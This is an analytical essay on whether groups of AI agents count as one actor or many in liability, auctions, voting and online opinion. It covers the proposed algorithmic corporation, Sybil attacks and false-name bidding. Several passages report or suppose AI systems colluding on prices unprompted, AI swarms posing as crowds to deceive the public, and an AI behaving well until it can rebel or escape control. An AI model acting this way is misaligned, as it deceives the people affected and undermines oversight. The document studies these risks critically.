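The count also affects what owners do before anything goes wrong. Suppose van 3 carries industrial chemicals and has a 20% chance this year of a spill that would cost its victims €300,000. A better tank costs €25,000 and cuts the chance to 5%. For society, the tank is worth buying because it reduces the expected harm by €45,000, from €60,000 to €15,000.

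Whether anyone buys it depends on how much the liable party could lose. A company can't pay out more than it has, and its shareholders normally don't have to make up the difference. The table compares an owner with €500,000 in assets, a separate company with only €20,000, and ten such companies that are liable together.

| | One owner, €500,000 | Van 3's own company, €20,000 | Ten companies together, €200,000 |
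|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payment with the old tank | €60,000 | €4,000 | €40,000 |
| Expected payment with the new tank | €15,000 | €1,000 | €10,000 |
| Saving | €45,000 | €3,000 | €30,000 |
| Worth spending €25,000? | Yes | No | Yes |

The small company wouldn't buy the better tank even if a court excused everybody who had bought one, because the purchase would then save the company only €4,000. In this example, a party needs about €167,000 at stake before the tank pays for itself. The ten companies together have more than that at stake, although they couldn't compensate the victims in full.

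*Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite, involved an arrangement much like this one. A taxi hit a man, and he sued its owner, who had divided his taxis among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court refused to make the owner pay merely because the companies had too little money. It said a victim could instead try to show that the ten companies were fragments of one larger business. That would make the larger business liable, as in the last column of the table, but not the owner personally.

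Under *Copperweld*, a parent and the subsidiaries it owns outright are one actor when they agree on prices. *Walkovszky* shows that ten companies with a common owner can still be separate actors when one of them injures somebody. An owner can therefore benefit when its companies count as one actor in a competition case and as ten in an accident case.

Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem without changing the count. If van 3's company had to insure against the full €300,000, a fair premium would be €60,000 with the old tank and €15,000 with the new one, so the company would have good reason to buy it. But this would work only if the insurer could check which tank the van had.

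### Liability along a chain of agents

The vans' owners are at least easy to list. It is harder to say who should pay when an orchestrator built by one firm hires subagents built by others. An AI agent has no money of its own under current law, so a claim has to reach a person or company behind it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe several ways in which American law could do this:

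- **Careless selection.** A company may be liable if it gave the job to an agent without reasonable checks.
- **Careless supervision.** It may be liable if it failed to watch the agent properly. Once an orchestrator starts choosing its own subagents, Gabison and Xian think a claim is more likely to take this form.
- **Vicarious liability.** An employer pays for wrongs that employees commit as part of their job, even if the employer was careful. This normally doesn't apply to independent contractors, and courts look at the contract and the degree of control to tell the two apart.
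- **The provider's own liability.** If a court treats the agent as a defective product, its provider can be liable however careful it was. If the court treats the agent as a service, the victim usually has to prove carelessness.

How much supervision is reasonable depends on the risk. Gabison and Xian contrast an agent that books a holiday with one that designs a public library, chooses the materials and orders them. A company may need to check the library agent's work at every stage, which becomes harder when the orchestrator passes parts of that work to subagents the company never deals with.

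Gabison and Xian object that holding only the orchestrator's operator liable, as the one-centre view suggests, gives nobody an incentive to improve the subagents. They don't develop the point, but suppose firm A runs an orchestrator and rents a route-planning subagent from firm B. The subagent has a 10% chance of causing €200,000 of harm. B could reduce this chance to 4% by spending €5,000 on a repair, which would lower the expected harm by €12,000. If B is liable for the harm, the repair saves it €7,000 on average after the expense, but if only A is liable, B loses the €5,000.

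Their objection is a little too strong, because A can bargain with B. A would save €12,000 in expected payments, so it could offer B €8,000 to make the repair, and both would gain. Gabison and Xian themselves cite the economist Ronald Coase in favour of letting firms divide such risks by contract once the law has made clear who is liable. But A has to know that the subagent is the weak point, and be able to check that B has repaired it. An orchestrator that hires thirty subagents for a few minutes each is unlikely to negotiate with all their developers. (If A also owns the subagent, the difficulty disappears, because A pays for the harm and decides on the repair.)

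Charging only B would have the opposite fault, since A would gain nothing by choosing its subagents carefully. A court could divide the payment according to what each firm contributed, but Gabison and Xian say courts dislike this because the shares are hard to estimate. When the causes can't be separated, courts can use joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full amount from any of the firms. If three firms caused a €300,000 loss and two are bankrupt, the third pays everything. This solves the problem of many hands for the victim, but a firm that contributed little may bear most of the cost.

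Gabison and Xian also expect that courts may sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, or treat the use of multi-agent systems as a risky activity that makes the operator liable however careful they were. The victim would then not have to identify which agent failed. They base these predictions largely on hypothetical cases. They consider systems of up to tens of agents and doubt that anyone will widely deploy much larger ones soon, though Kimi K2.5 already allows larger ones.

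British law on self-driving vehicles separates compensating victims from determining fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which Gabison and Xian mention, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The victim deals with one party, and the insurer, which has more money and expertise, investigates who was at fault.

### The algorithmic corporation

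All these rules make humans or their companies pay. Arbel and colleagues think the law must also be able to penalise AI agents themselves, which requires thick identity as well as thin. Their proposed algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", is meant to provide both.

An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, like an ordinary company. Humans would own it, AIs would run it, and a public registry would record the owners' names. When the A-corp starts, one AI manager would receive a secret digital key, and anything it signed with that key would legally count as the A-corp's act. The manager could also issue tokens with narrower powers. In the home-network story, Claude could allow one copy to inspect the router's settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check the signature against the registry before dealing with either copy.

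Outsiders would thus deal with one party, the A-corp, and victims could hold it liable. It couldn't escape a bad contract by arguing that a subagent had exceeded its role, because the law would recognise only the A-corp, not the agents inside it. Investigators could still follow the signatures back to the token that authorised the mistake, so for signed acts, engineers would keep much of the benefit of counting the agents separately.

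The more ambitious claim is that A-corps would lead AIs to sort themselves by their goals. The argument is that an AI can achieve little without money, energy and computing power. The A-corp holds these resources, and a court can take them away. A manager that gives wide powers to an AI with different goals may therefore lose money to the wrong project or to fines. So a sensible manager gives wide powers only to AIs that share its goals, and gives the rest small, temporary permissions.

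Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one that has to book a flight to Istanbul and one that has to book a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy, which holds the key, may let the other copy research taxis to the airport and let it do more as trust grows, but it has good reason not to hand over the whole travel budget. An AI that doesn't share the manager's goals can still work for the A-corp in return for some computing time of its own. The common goals are therefore mainly those of the AIs at the top.

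Managers will sometimes trust the wrong AI. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to deal with these mistakes, because an A-corp whose managers pursue conflicting goals will waste its resources and run out of money. The A-corps that survive should be those whose managers share a goal, and they should respond to fines and damages as a single agent would.

### Would control of resources sort the AIs?

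Arbel and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that they treat AIs too much like people, who fear punishment and want things. They again reply that goal-directed behaviour is enough. That reply is fair, but the sorting argument needs AIs that act to protect resources they will use later. A subagent that exists for ten minutes to finish one task may disregard next year's budget. Competition can still eliminate A-corps that employ such subagents carelessly, but only after the harm has happened.

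Another objection is that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to rebel, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power. The reply is that the A-corp would gather its resources where the state can see and confiscate them, that honest trade would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would want to defend the legal order they profit from. These checks work as long as the state and the other A-corps remain stronger than the one that rebels. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps can't solve the whole problem.

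They also consider the worry that successful A-corps would leave AIs in control of much of the economy. They answer that the profits from automation will go to somebody in any case, and that voters could tax A-corps or ban them from critical sectors. But if A-corps came to hold a large share of the wealth, voters might find it harder to keep the power to do either.

Arbel and colleagues say earlier in the article that they will discuss AIs that evade punishment by switching identities and AIs that cause a single catastrophic harm, but their section on objections covers neither. Losing the A-corp's assets would not deter an AI that could achieve its goal through one illegal act, because it would have no further use for those assets afterwards. Switching raises a similar problem if the AIs behind a bankrupt A-corp can start again in a new one. Arbel and colleagues point out that registering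 and funding a new A-corp costs money, which would slow this down.

Money is also the weak point in their treatment of the owners, who would have limited liability by default. An A-corp with €20,000 would have the same reason as van 3's company to do without the safer tank. Arbel and colleagues rely on courts to readily make owners pay personally when an A-corp has too little capital, but *Walkovszky* suggests that courts may be reluctant. The article leaves open making owners fully liable if experience shows a need. Requiring every A-corp to hold enough capital or insurance for the risks it takes would be a more direct solution.

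In a footnote to the article, Arbel and colleagues raise what may be the most serious difficulty for the sorting argument. The human owner can take out all the A-corp's assets as dividends and close it down, so the AIs control the resources only while the owner lets them, and a fine mostly costs the owner money. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let productive AIs spend part of the earnings on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Some owners might, but the AIs' incentive would then be only as strong as the salary.

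The digital keys have a narrower limitation, which is that they only help when someone checks them. A bank can refuse to deal with an agent that shows no valid token, but a pedestrian has no chance to check van 3's token before it hits her. The access points in the home-network story accepted a default password and would have accepted it from an unregistered agent too. Arbel and colleagues recognise that market pressure won't protect strangers, so they would eventually require AIs to use A-corps for significant public actions and require businesses to check their credentials. This would catch many unregistered agents when they tried to buy something. It would be less effective against an agent that already had the computing power it needed and entered no contracts.

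Other legal scholars doubt that the law should have such entities. Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime, and warned that they could register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues answer that a large country could make registration a condition of access to its markets and computing power. Gabison and Xian note that attempts to have an AI system recognised as a separate entity have failed and will probably continue to fail. An A-corp may have a better chance, because it is a company with human owners and doesn't make any AI a legal person. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that software partly governs. That precedent supports the legal form, but nobody has tested whether AIs would sort themselves by their goals inside it.

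### A theorem about unassigned responsibility

Arbel and colleagues assume that better records and incentives can close the gap in accountability. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that for some groups of humans and AI agents no scheme for dividing responsibility among the members can succeed. They require an acceptable scheme to meet four conditions for every type of outcome:

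- **Attributability.** Only members whose actions affected the outcome bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability bound.** A member's share of responsibility can't exceed the probability that the member could have given the outcome, knowing its own action.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one member bears more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to exactly one.

The theorem concerns groups containing a feedback loop that includes at least one human and one AI agent. For example, van 3's agent, the dispatcher and a human supervisor form a three-member loop when the van's agent proposes a route, the dispatcher revises it, the supervisor approves or rejects it, and the van's agent adapts its next proposal to the supervisor's response.

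Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between zero and one. The first measures how often the agent does things its supervisor would not approve, and the second measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If these are 0.9 and 0.8 for van 3's agent, its score is 0.72. If the dispatcher scores 0.76, the loop's autonomy is 0.72, because the theorem uses the lowest score in the loop.

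The "accountability horizon" is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members in the smallest such loop. With three members it is about 0.67, so the vans' loop is above it. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability nobody else can bear responsibility for them.
2. No member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, because each depends on at least one agent that it can't fully predict. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share can be above 0.28 either.
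3. The three shares therefore add up to at most 0.84, but completeness requires 1. At least 0.16 of the responsibility has nowhere to go.

More audits help only if they also make the agents more predictable, which lowers their autonomy score. The theorem applies only if the AI agents adapt to the human's responses within the same round of decisions, because otherwise there is no loop.

The limit of 0.28 depends on three technical assumptions. Each AI agent's behaviour must be a mixture of what a human would approve and what the agent does on its own, members must have some foresight of exactly the outcomes they affect, and the loop must settle into one stable pattern. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that the mixture can be approximate and a weaker condition can replace it.

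The foreseeability bound and completeness matter more, and together they are too strict even for ordinary accidents. Suppose a driver runs a red light, knowing there is a 5% chance of hitting someone, and hits a cyclist who was doing nothing wrong. Most people would hold the driver fully responsible, but the bound limits the driver's share to 0.05, and no one else can take the other 0.95. This problem arises without any AI or feedback loop. Courts commonly ask whether a harm was foreseeable at all, and don't reduce the driver's share because the harm was unlikely.

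This also casts doubt on the companion result, that an acceptable scheme always exists below the horizon. The proof requires the members' foresight to add up to at least one. Tibebu and Shemtaga take this requirement from a principle about legal causes rather than deriving it from their model. If each of the loop's three members gave an accident a 5% chance, the total would be only 0.15, however little autonomy the AI agents had.

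The proof's first step is questionable too. An appendix argues that no outsider can affect the outcomes of any such loop, because an outsider's action doesn't change the rules the members follow. But the action can change the information they apply those rules to. If a customer outside the loop orders an urgent delivery, the members may settle on a different route.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and every result matched its predictions. They describe this as a check on the model's internal consistency, and it provides no evidence about real systems. Their two worked examples with loops, a hospital and a trading firm, use invented numbers and score 0.175 and 0.621, both below the horizon of 0.67.

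The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity. Weakening completeness raises the horizon but does not remove it. By contrast, Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Joint and several liability also avoids it, because each firm can be liable for the whole amount and the shares needn't add up to one. The theorem is therefore a problem for people who count many actors and insist on dividing responsibility exactly among them.

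### Providers and deployers

Tibebu and Shemtaga warn that the EU's AI Act may fail for highly autonomous systems with such loops, because it assumes that "providers" and "deployers" can bear meaningful responsibility. Roughly, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in its work. But the Act mostly sets duties for these businesses before and during use, so it doesn't need to divide responsibility for an outcome into shares. For high-risk systems, for example, the provider must manage risks and design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it.

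Gabison and Xian explain that the Act's term "AI system" covers the AI and the infrastructure around it, and that such a system may contain one agent or many. If a software firm sells a dispatcher and ten driving agents as one product, the firm is the provider of the whole product. A delivery company that runs it is the deployer.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes it substantially, takes over the provider's duties. Firms that supply parts of the system must agree in writing to give the provider the information and help it needs. Regulators therefore have one main party to approach, and that party has to collect what it needs from the others.

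The Act doesn't settle who compensates a victim, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly does for products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim the full amount from any business liable for the damage, including the maker of a defective component. A pedestrian could sue the firm that sold the whole dispatch system without first proving which agent inside it failed.

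California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, also begins with the developer, requiring large developers to assess the risk that a model will escape their control. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law doesn't explain how to attribute an escape when the model runs as millions of instances or starts subagents. That omission matters a good deal for deciding what to shut down, though it matters little for deciding which company must file a report.

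These rules work best when somebody has assembled the agents into a product. Ten independent vans may run ten different systems, each with its own provider and deployer. If the vans block an ambulance because each reacts sensibly to the other nine, every provider may have met its duties, and the group as a whole has no provider. An orchestrator that finds its subagents on an open marketplace falls in between. The company running it might count as having changed the product or as using several products at once, and only the first reading would make it answerable as the provider of the whole.

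## How the count changes bargaining, bidding and voting

Two vans can trade, bargain or compete only if one can gain something that the other doesn't. Ten independent vans form 45 pairs, and any pair might swap parcels, take turns at a loading bay or compete for a customer. If the ten vans are one party, they have no such dealings among themselves, and a shop that needs a delivery has one party to bargain with instead of ten.

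Outsiders sometimes prefer to bargain with a single actor. Suppose the city wants all ten vans to keep off a bridge for a day, which is worth $1,000 to the city and would cost each van $50. If one owner has all the vans, that owner would lose $500, so any price between $500 and $1,000 suits both sides, and one agreement covers every van. If each van has a different owner, all ten must sign. Once nine have signed for $50 each, the city could pay up to $550 for the last signature without losing money overall. Every owner would therefore like to sign last, and the deal may fail even though everyone could gain from it.

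The shop would rather deal with ten owners than one. Suppose a delivery costs $5 to make with van 3 and $6 with van 7, and the shop would pay up to $9. If the vans have rival owners, van 3's owner can't charge much more than $6 without losing the job. If one owner has both vans, the shop may pay nearly $9, unless another carrier offers less.

The shop may also lose independent checks. Suppose each van reports whether a road is open and is right 80% of the time. If the vans' mistakes are unrelated, the majority of three vans is right 89.6% of the time, and the majority of nine about 98%. If all nine repeat one dispatcher's map that is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right only 80% of the time. Separate ownership doesn't prevent this. Nine rival owners who buy the same map still make the shop nine offers, but their road reports all repeat the map's errors.

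The right number of votes therefore depends on what the vote is for. In a city vote on parking charges, the ten owners who share a dispatcher have a good claim to ten votes, because each has money at stake. In a vote on whether the bridge is safe, their ten vans may add only one opinion, the dispatcher's. The self-organising fleet is the opposite case, because one owner pays the charges but ten sets of sensors collect data on the bridge.

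### One voter with many names

Suppose the ten independent owners vote online on which street to close, and owner 3 registers ten times. Owner 3 then outvotes the other nine, ten votes to nine. Praise from invented customers could similarly give van 3 a good reputation.

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack* (2002), in which Douceur studied networks of computers that keep copies of one another's files. Five copies on five machines are safer than one, but if a single machine poses as all five, its failure destroys every copy. Douceur concluded that in a large network it is practically impossible to tell from messages alone whether two names belong to two machines, unless a central authority vouches for the names.

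Without an authority, a computer can test each newcomer itself, for example with a puzzle that takes a lot of calculation, or it can accept newcomers that existing members vouch for. Douceur proved that both methods have serious limits:

- An attacker with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as fifty members, because the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest to solve.
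- The computer must test all the newcomers at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and collect any number of names.
- If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, five dishonest members can bring in any number of invented ones.
- Members who vouch must also coordinate when they test. If 100 honest members each test newcomers whenever they like, one weak machine can show a different name to each group of five and end up with 20 names.

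In the last case, a system that could survive 30% dishonest names would survive only 1.5% dishonest machines.

These results assume that every message arrives and that nobody can block anyone else's, which the real internet doesn't guarantee. The puzzles work best when all the members have similar resources, which is hardly true of AI agents, since one may run on a phone and another in a data centre. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, an older review of 90 papers, found no general solution. Most of the proposals it reviewed relied on testing members' resources.

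### Two names in an auction

Bidders can also profit from using extra names in an auction. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002; journal version 2004) studies false-name bids, which are bids made under invented names, in auctions where people can bid on combinations of items.

In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a well-known auction design, the auctioneer awards the items so that the total of the winners' declared values is as high as possible. Each winner then pays the loss its presence causes the other bidders. If each bidder uses only one name, no bidder can do better than to declare what the items are worth to it.

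Suppose the city auctions the right to deliver in two zones, north and south. Owner 3 values each zone at 6 and the pair at 12. A rival values the pair at 8 but has no use for either zone alone.

| | Owner 3 uses one name | Owner 3 uses two names |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 12 for the pair | 6 for north under one name, 6 for south under the other |
| Others' total if this name stays away | 8, as the rival wins | 8, as the rival wins |
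| Others' total if this name takes part | 0 | 6, which goes to the other name |
| Payment | 8 | 2 for each name, 4 in all |

Owner 3 wins both zones whether it bids under one name or two, but with two names it pays the city 4 less. The payment falls because the formula subtracts the second name's gain from the first name's bill, as if the gain went to a different owner.

If the two names belonged to two people who each wanted one zone, 2 would be the correct price for each. The auctioneer would see the same bids in both cases. To set the right price, the auctioneer has to know whether one person keeps both gains, which is the fact the principal-based view relies on.

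Owner 3 can do even better by exaggerating. If each name bids 8 for its zone, the others' total is 8 with or without that name, so each name pays nothing. The trick can backfire if more bidders join. If two newcomers each offered 7 for a different zone, owner 3 would still win both zones but would pay 14 for zones worth 12.

False names are profitable here because the rival insists on having both zones. If the rival valued each zone separately at 4, owner 3 would pay 8 under one name or two. Yokoo and colleagues prove more generally that false names don't help in this kind of auction if raising the price of one item never makes any bidder want another item less.

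They also prove that no auction for combinations can always award the items to those who value them most and make it best for everybody to bid honestly under one name. The numbers above are enough to show why:

1. Suppose two people each value one zone at 6, and the rival values the pair at 8. The two people should win, since 12 is more than 8. Each would still win by claiming a value just above 2, and the auction can't charge a winner more than the value they declared. So neither can pay more than about 2, or they would be better off making the lower claim.
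2. An owner who values both zones at 6 can therefore pay no more than about 4 for the pair. If the price were higher, the owner would bid under two names.
3. Now take an owner who values each zone at only 3. The rival should win, since 8 is more than 6. But this owner can claim to value each zone at 6, win both and pay about 4 for zones worth 6.

One solution is to sell the zones only as a pair. Owner 3 then pays 8, and a second name is no use. But if two different people want one zone each, neither can outbid the rival alone, and the pair goes to somebody who values it at 8 even though the two of them together value it at 12. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes a more flexible design that also resists false names. In its simulations, the design produced more value than always selling the items together, though it can't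 guarantee the best result. *False-name bidding in first-price combinatorial auctions with incomplete information* (Iwasaki, Katsuragi and Yokoo) reports that researchers have since developed several such auctions. An auctioneer who can't tell how many bidders there are can therefore still run a sale, but some items may not go to the people who value them most.

### Many parties that bid as one

If the two people who each want one zone share a dispatcher, the dispatcher can bid $8 for each of them, and neither pays anything. Checking for false names would not detect this, because they are real people with separate interests. Yokoo and colleagues note that an auction can be safe against false names but not against groups of bidders acting together, or the reverse. For example, selling the zones only as a pair makes a second name useless, but owner 3 could still pay the rival $3 not to bid.

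Bidding together can also help the buyer. In *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, Kalesha Bullard of DeepMind describes coalitional skill games, in which each task requires certain skills and a coalition can take on any task for which its members have the skills between them. Suppose a hospital needs a delivery that requires both a refrigerator and a lifting platform, and van 3 has one while van 7 has the other. If the two owners bid together, the hospital gets an offer it wouldn't otherwise have. But if each van could do the whole job alone, a joint bid would leave the hospital with one fewer offer.

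An open coalition at least lets the hospital see that it has only one offer and look for another. If the coalition is hidden, owners 3 and 7 might agree to quote $8.90 and $9, and the hospital would choose the cheaper quote believing it had compared two independent offers. This deceives the hospital in the same way as owner 3 quoting under two names, because both make one decision look like two.

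Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, say collusion generally means secretive cooperation at others' expense, and warn that AI systems may learn to collude without their developers instructing them to. Their main example is German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from 2017. The software adjusts prices using data such as past prices, the weather and information about competitors. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets where a station had a competitor.

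Hammond and colleagues think these results strongly suggest that the programs learned to collude. Collusion would raise margins, but so might software that is better at detecting when drivers will pay more. Pricing programs can also reach odd prices that help nobody. In 2011, two simple programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. The evidence of collusion would be stronger if a station that cut its price set off a price war, and prices then returned to the high level. Most of the other research that Hammond and colleagues cite is theoretical or uses simple simulated markets, and few of the studies cover agents built on language models.

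An election organiser also has to watch for collusion and false identities, but the two don't always call for the same correction. Ten real owners who agree in advance how to vote on parking charges still have a claim to ten votes, while an owner who invents nine others should get only one. But when the vote is on a factual question, such as whether a bridge is safe, ten owners who have agreed to give the same answer may add no more information than one owner using ten names.

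### AI accounts that pose as a crowd

People on social media also count opinions, though less formally. Suppose a reader who gives a claim even odds sees five accounts make it, and each account is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. If the accounts are independent, the odds that the claim is true rise to 1,024 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4). If one person controls all five, the odds rise only to 4 to 1.

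Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that groups of AI agents could exploit this by making an opinion look widespread. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, share an objective while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to spot because they tended to repeat the same messages at the same times.

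These agents may also have no commander. Schroeder and colleagues expect them to adapt locally and check in with a central node only occasionally. An investigator who counted decision-makers might then find hundreds, even though one government or company had paid for all of them and stood to benefit.

The fox8 network was an early case. In Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), one of the researchers who uncovered it in 2023 describes more than a thousand X accounts that promoted cryptocurrency scams. The accounts held realistic conversations with each other and with people, and X's recommendation system then showed their posts more widely. The team's own detection program couldn't tell the accounts from people. The researchers found them because the operators had failed to remove messages in which ChatGPT refused a request. A better-run network would have removed those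 messages, so researchers may be finding mainly the badly run ones.

More recent campaigns needed less human work. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on freely available Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened their own fake accounts on platforms such as Instagram and TikTok, according to the Indian Express article *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*. Iran's accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities and gained nearly 80,000 followers.

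Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the campaigns were relatively crude. Okaz's *هل تحوّل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سلاح في حرب النفوذ؟* reports that the Israeli firm IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts for a campaign it called a safety experiment. About 1,000 of the accounts were active, and the campaign had little success in engaging users. All three outlets relay the same New York Times report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

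It is often unclear how much of a fake crowd is AI. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from simple automated accounts and from invented characters that people still largely direct. In a study of six races in the 2026 US midterm elections, the monitoring company Cyabra judged about 19,300 of about 168,000 accounts to be fake or coordinated, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*. These were probably a mixture of the three types, and a vice president of the company said that real people ran some of them.

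X has made a much larger claim, that it found 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese network. But Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* points out that only 200 of them were posting about AI data centres, the subject of X's announcement, and that X didn't list the accounts or explain what the rest were doing.

Some operations rely more on fake credibility than on a large number of fake identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, reports two campaigns, one linked to Russia and one to Iran, that used sham journalists and a think tank. Just two names can mislead a reader who trusts a newspaper and a research institute because they seem independent of each other.

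There is good evidence that such groups exist but much less that they change what people do. Cyabra found no evidence that the accounts had changed anybody's vote, and said real users still accounted for 99.8% of views on X. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran by hand. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI agents could reach more people at a lower cost, but nobody has yet shown that they have decided an election.

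### Proving that two names are two parties

If stopping Sybil attacks requires an authority, somebody has to decide what that authority should certify. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of identity: the trained model, the agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the person or organisation that gave the agent its authority. Ten vans with the same software could count as one by trained model and as ten by running process. For an auction, the fourth kind matters most because it shows who keeps the gains. A shop that wants independent reports about a road would also want to know whether the vans run the same model.

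*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an identifier that others could use to look up information about it. This would help an investigator learn whom to ask about an agent. But ten identifiers may belong to one owner, so the auctioneer also needs a reliable link from each instance to its principal. The algorithmic corporation's public register would provide this link for agents that use it.

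Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources, including technical standards, laws and industry reports, and found five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes:

- **Intent.** A valid credential doesn't show whether somebody has hijacked the agent and changed what it is trying to do.
- **Delegation.** When one agent hires another, which hires a third, no system in use can prove who authorised the last one. Owner 3 could stand behind two bidders without the auctioneer finding out.
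- **Integrity.** An operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent that all present the same credential, and so inflate votes or reputations.
- **Oversight.** Organisations often can't see what their agents are doing. In one survey they reported 82% confidence that they could govern their agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of them.
- **Cost.** Nobody has established how expensive it would be to check identities constantly across large fleets of agents.

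The integrity gap matters most for voting. An organiser could accept each credential only once, which would stop simple copying but not an operator who has ten credentials. Special hardware can tie a credential to a protected part of one machine, but an attacker can set up more machines. Limits on how often an agent may act make an attack slower and more expensive, but they don't show how many parties there are.

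Strict checks can also exclude real parties. Otsuka and colleagues observe that large companies have staff to manage credentials, while hobbyists and small organisations often don't. If the city required expensive credentials to bid for a delivery zone, the company with the fleet could easily comply, but the owner of a single van might drop out. The city would then receive fewer rival offers as well as fewer false bids.

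Proof-of-personhood credentials let somebody prove to a website that they are a real person, ideally without revealing which one. If each person could get only one credential, owner 3 couldn't vote ten times, however many agents worked for her. But such a credential doesn't show who wrote a message, and an auctioneer couldn't use it to find out whether two people are bidding on behalf of the same company.

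Schroeder and colleagues regard better proof of identity as one of the most promising defences, but list several problems. Millions of people online have no official identification, checks on faces or fingerprints threaten privacy, and criminals can take over verified accounts. Having to use real names may endanger whistleblowers and dissidents. The researchers suggest letting verified people post anonymously, repeating the checks from time to time and charging a small subscription fee. A fee works much like Douceur's puzzles, because the attacker's resources limit how many names the attacker can use. At $1 each, 10,000 false accounts would cost $10,000, which might deter a petty scammer but not a government.
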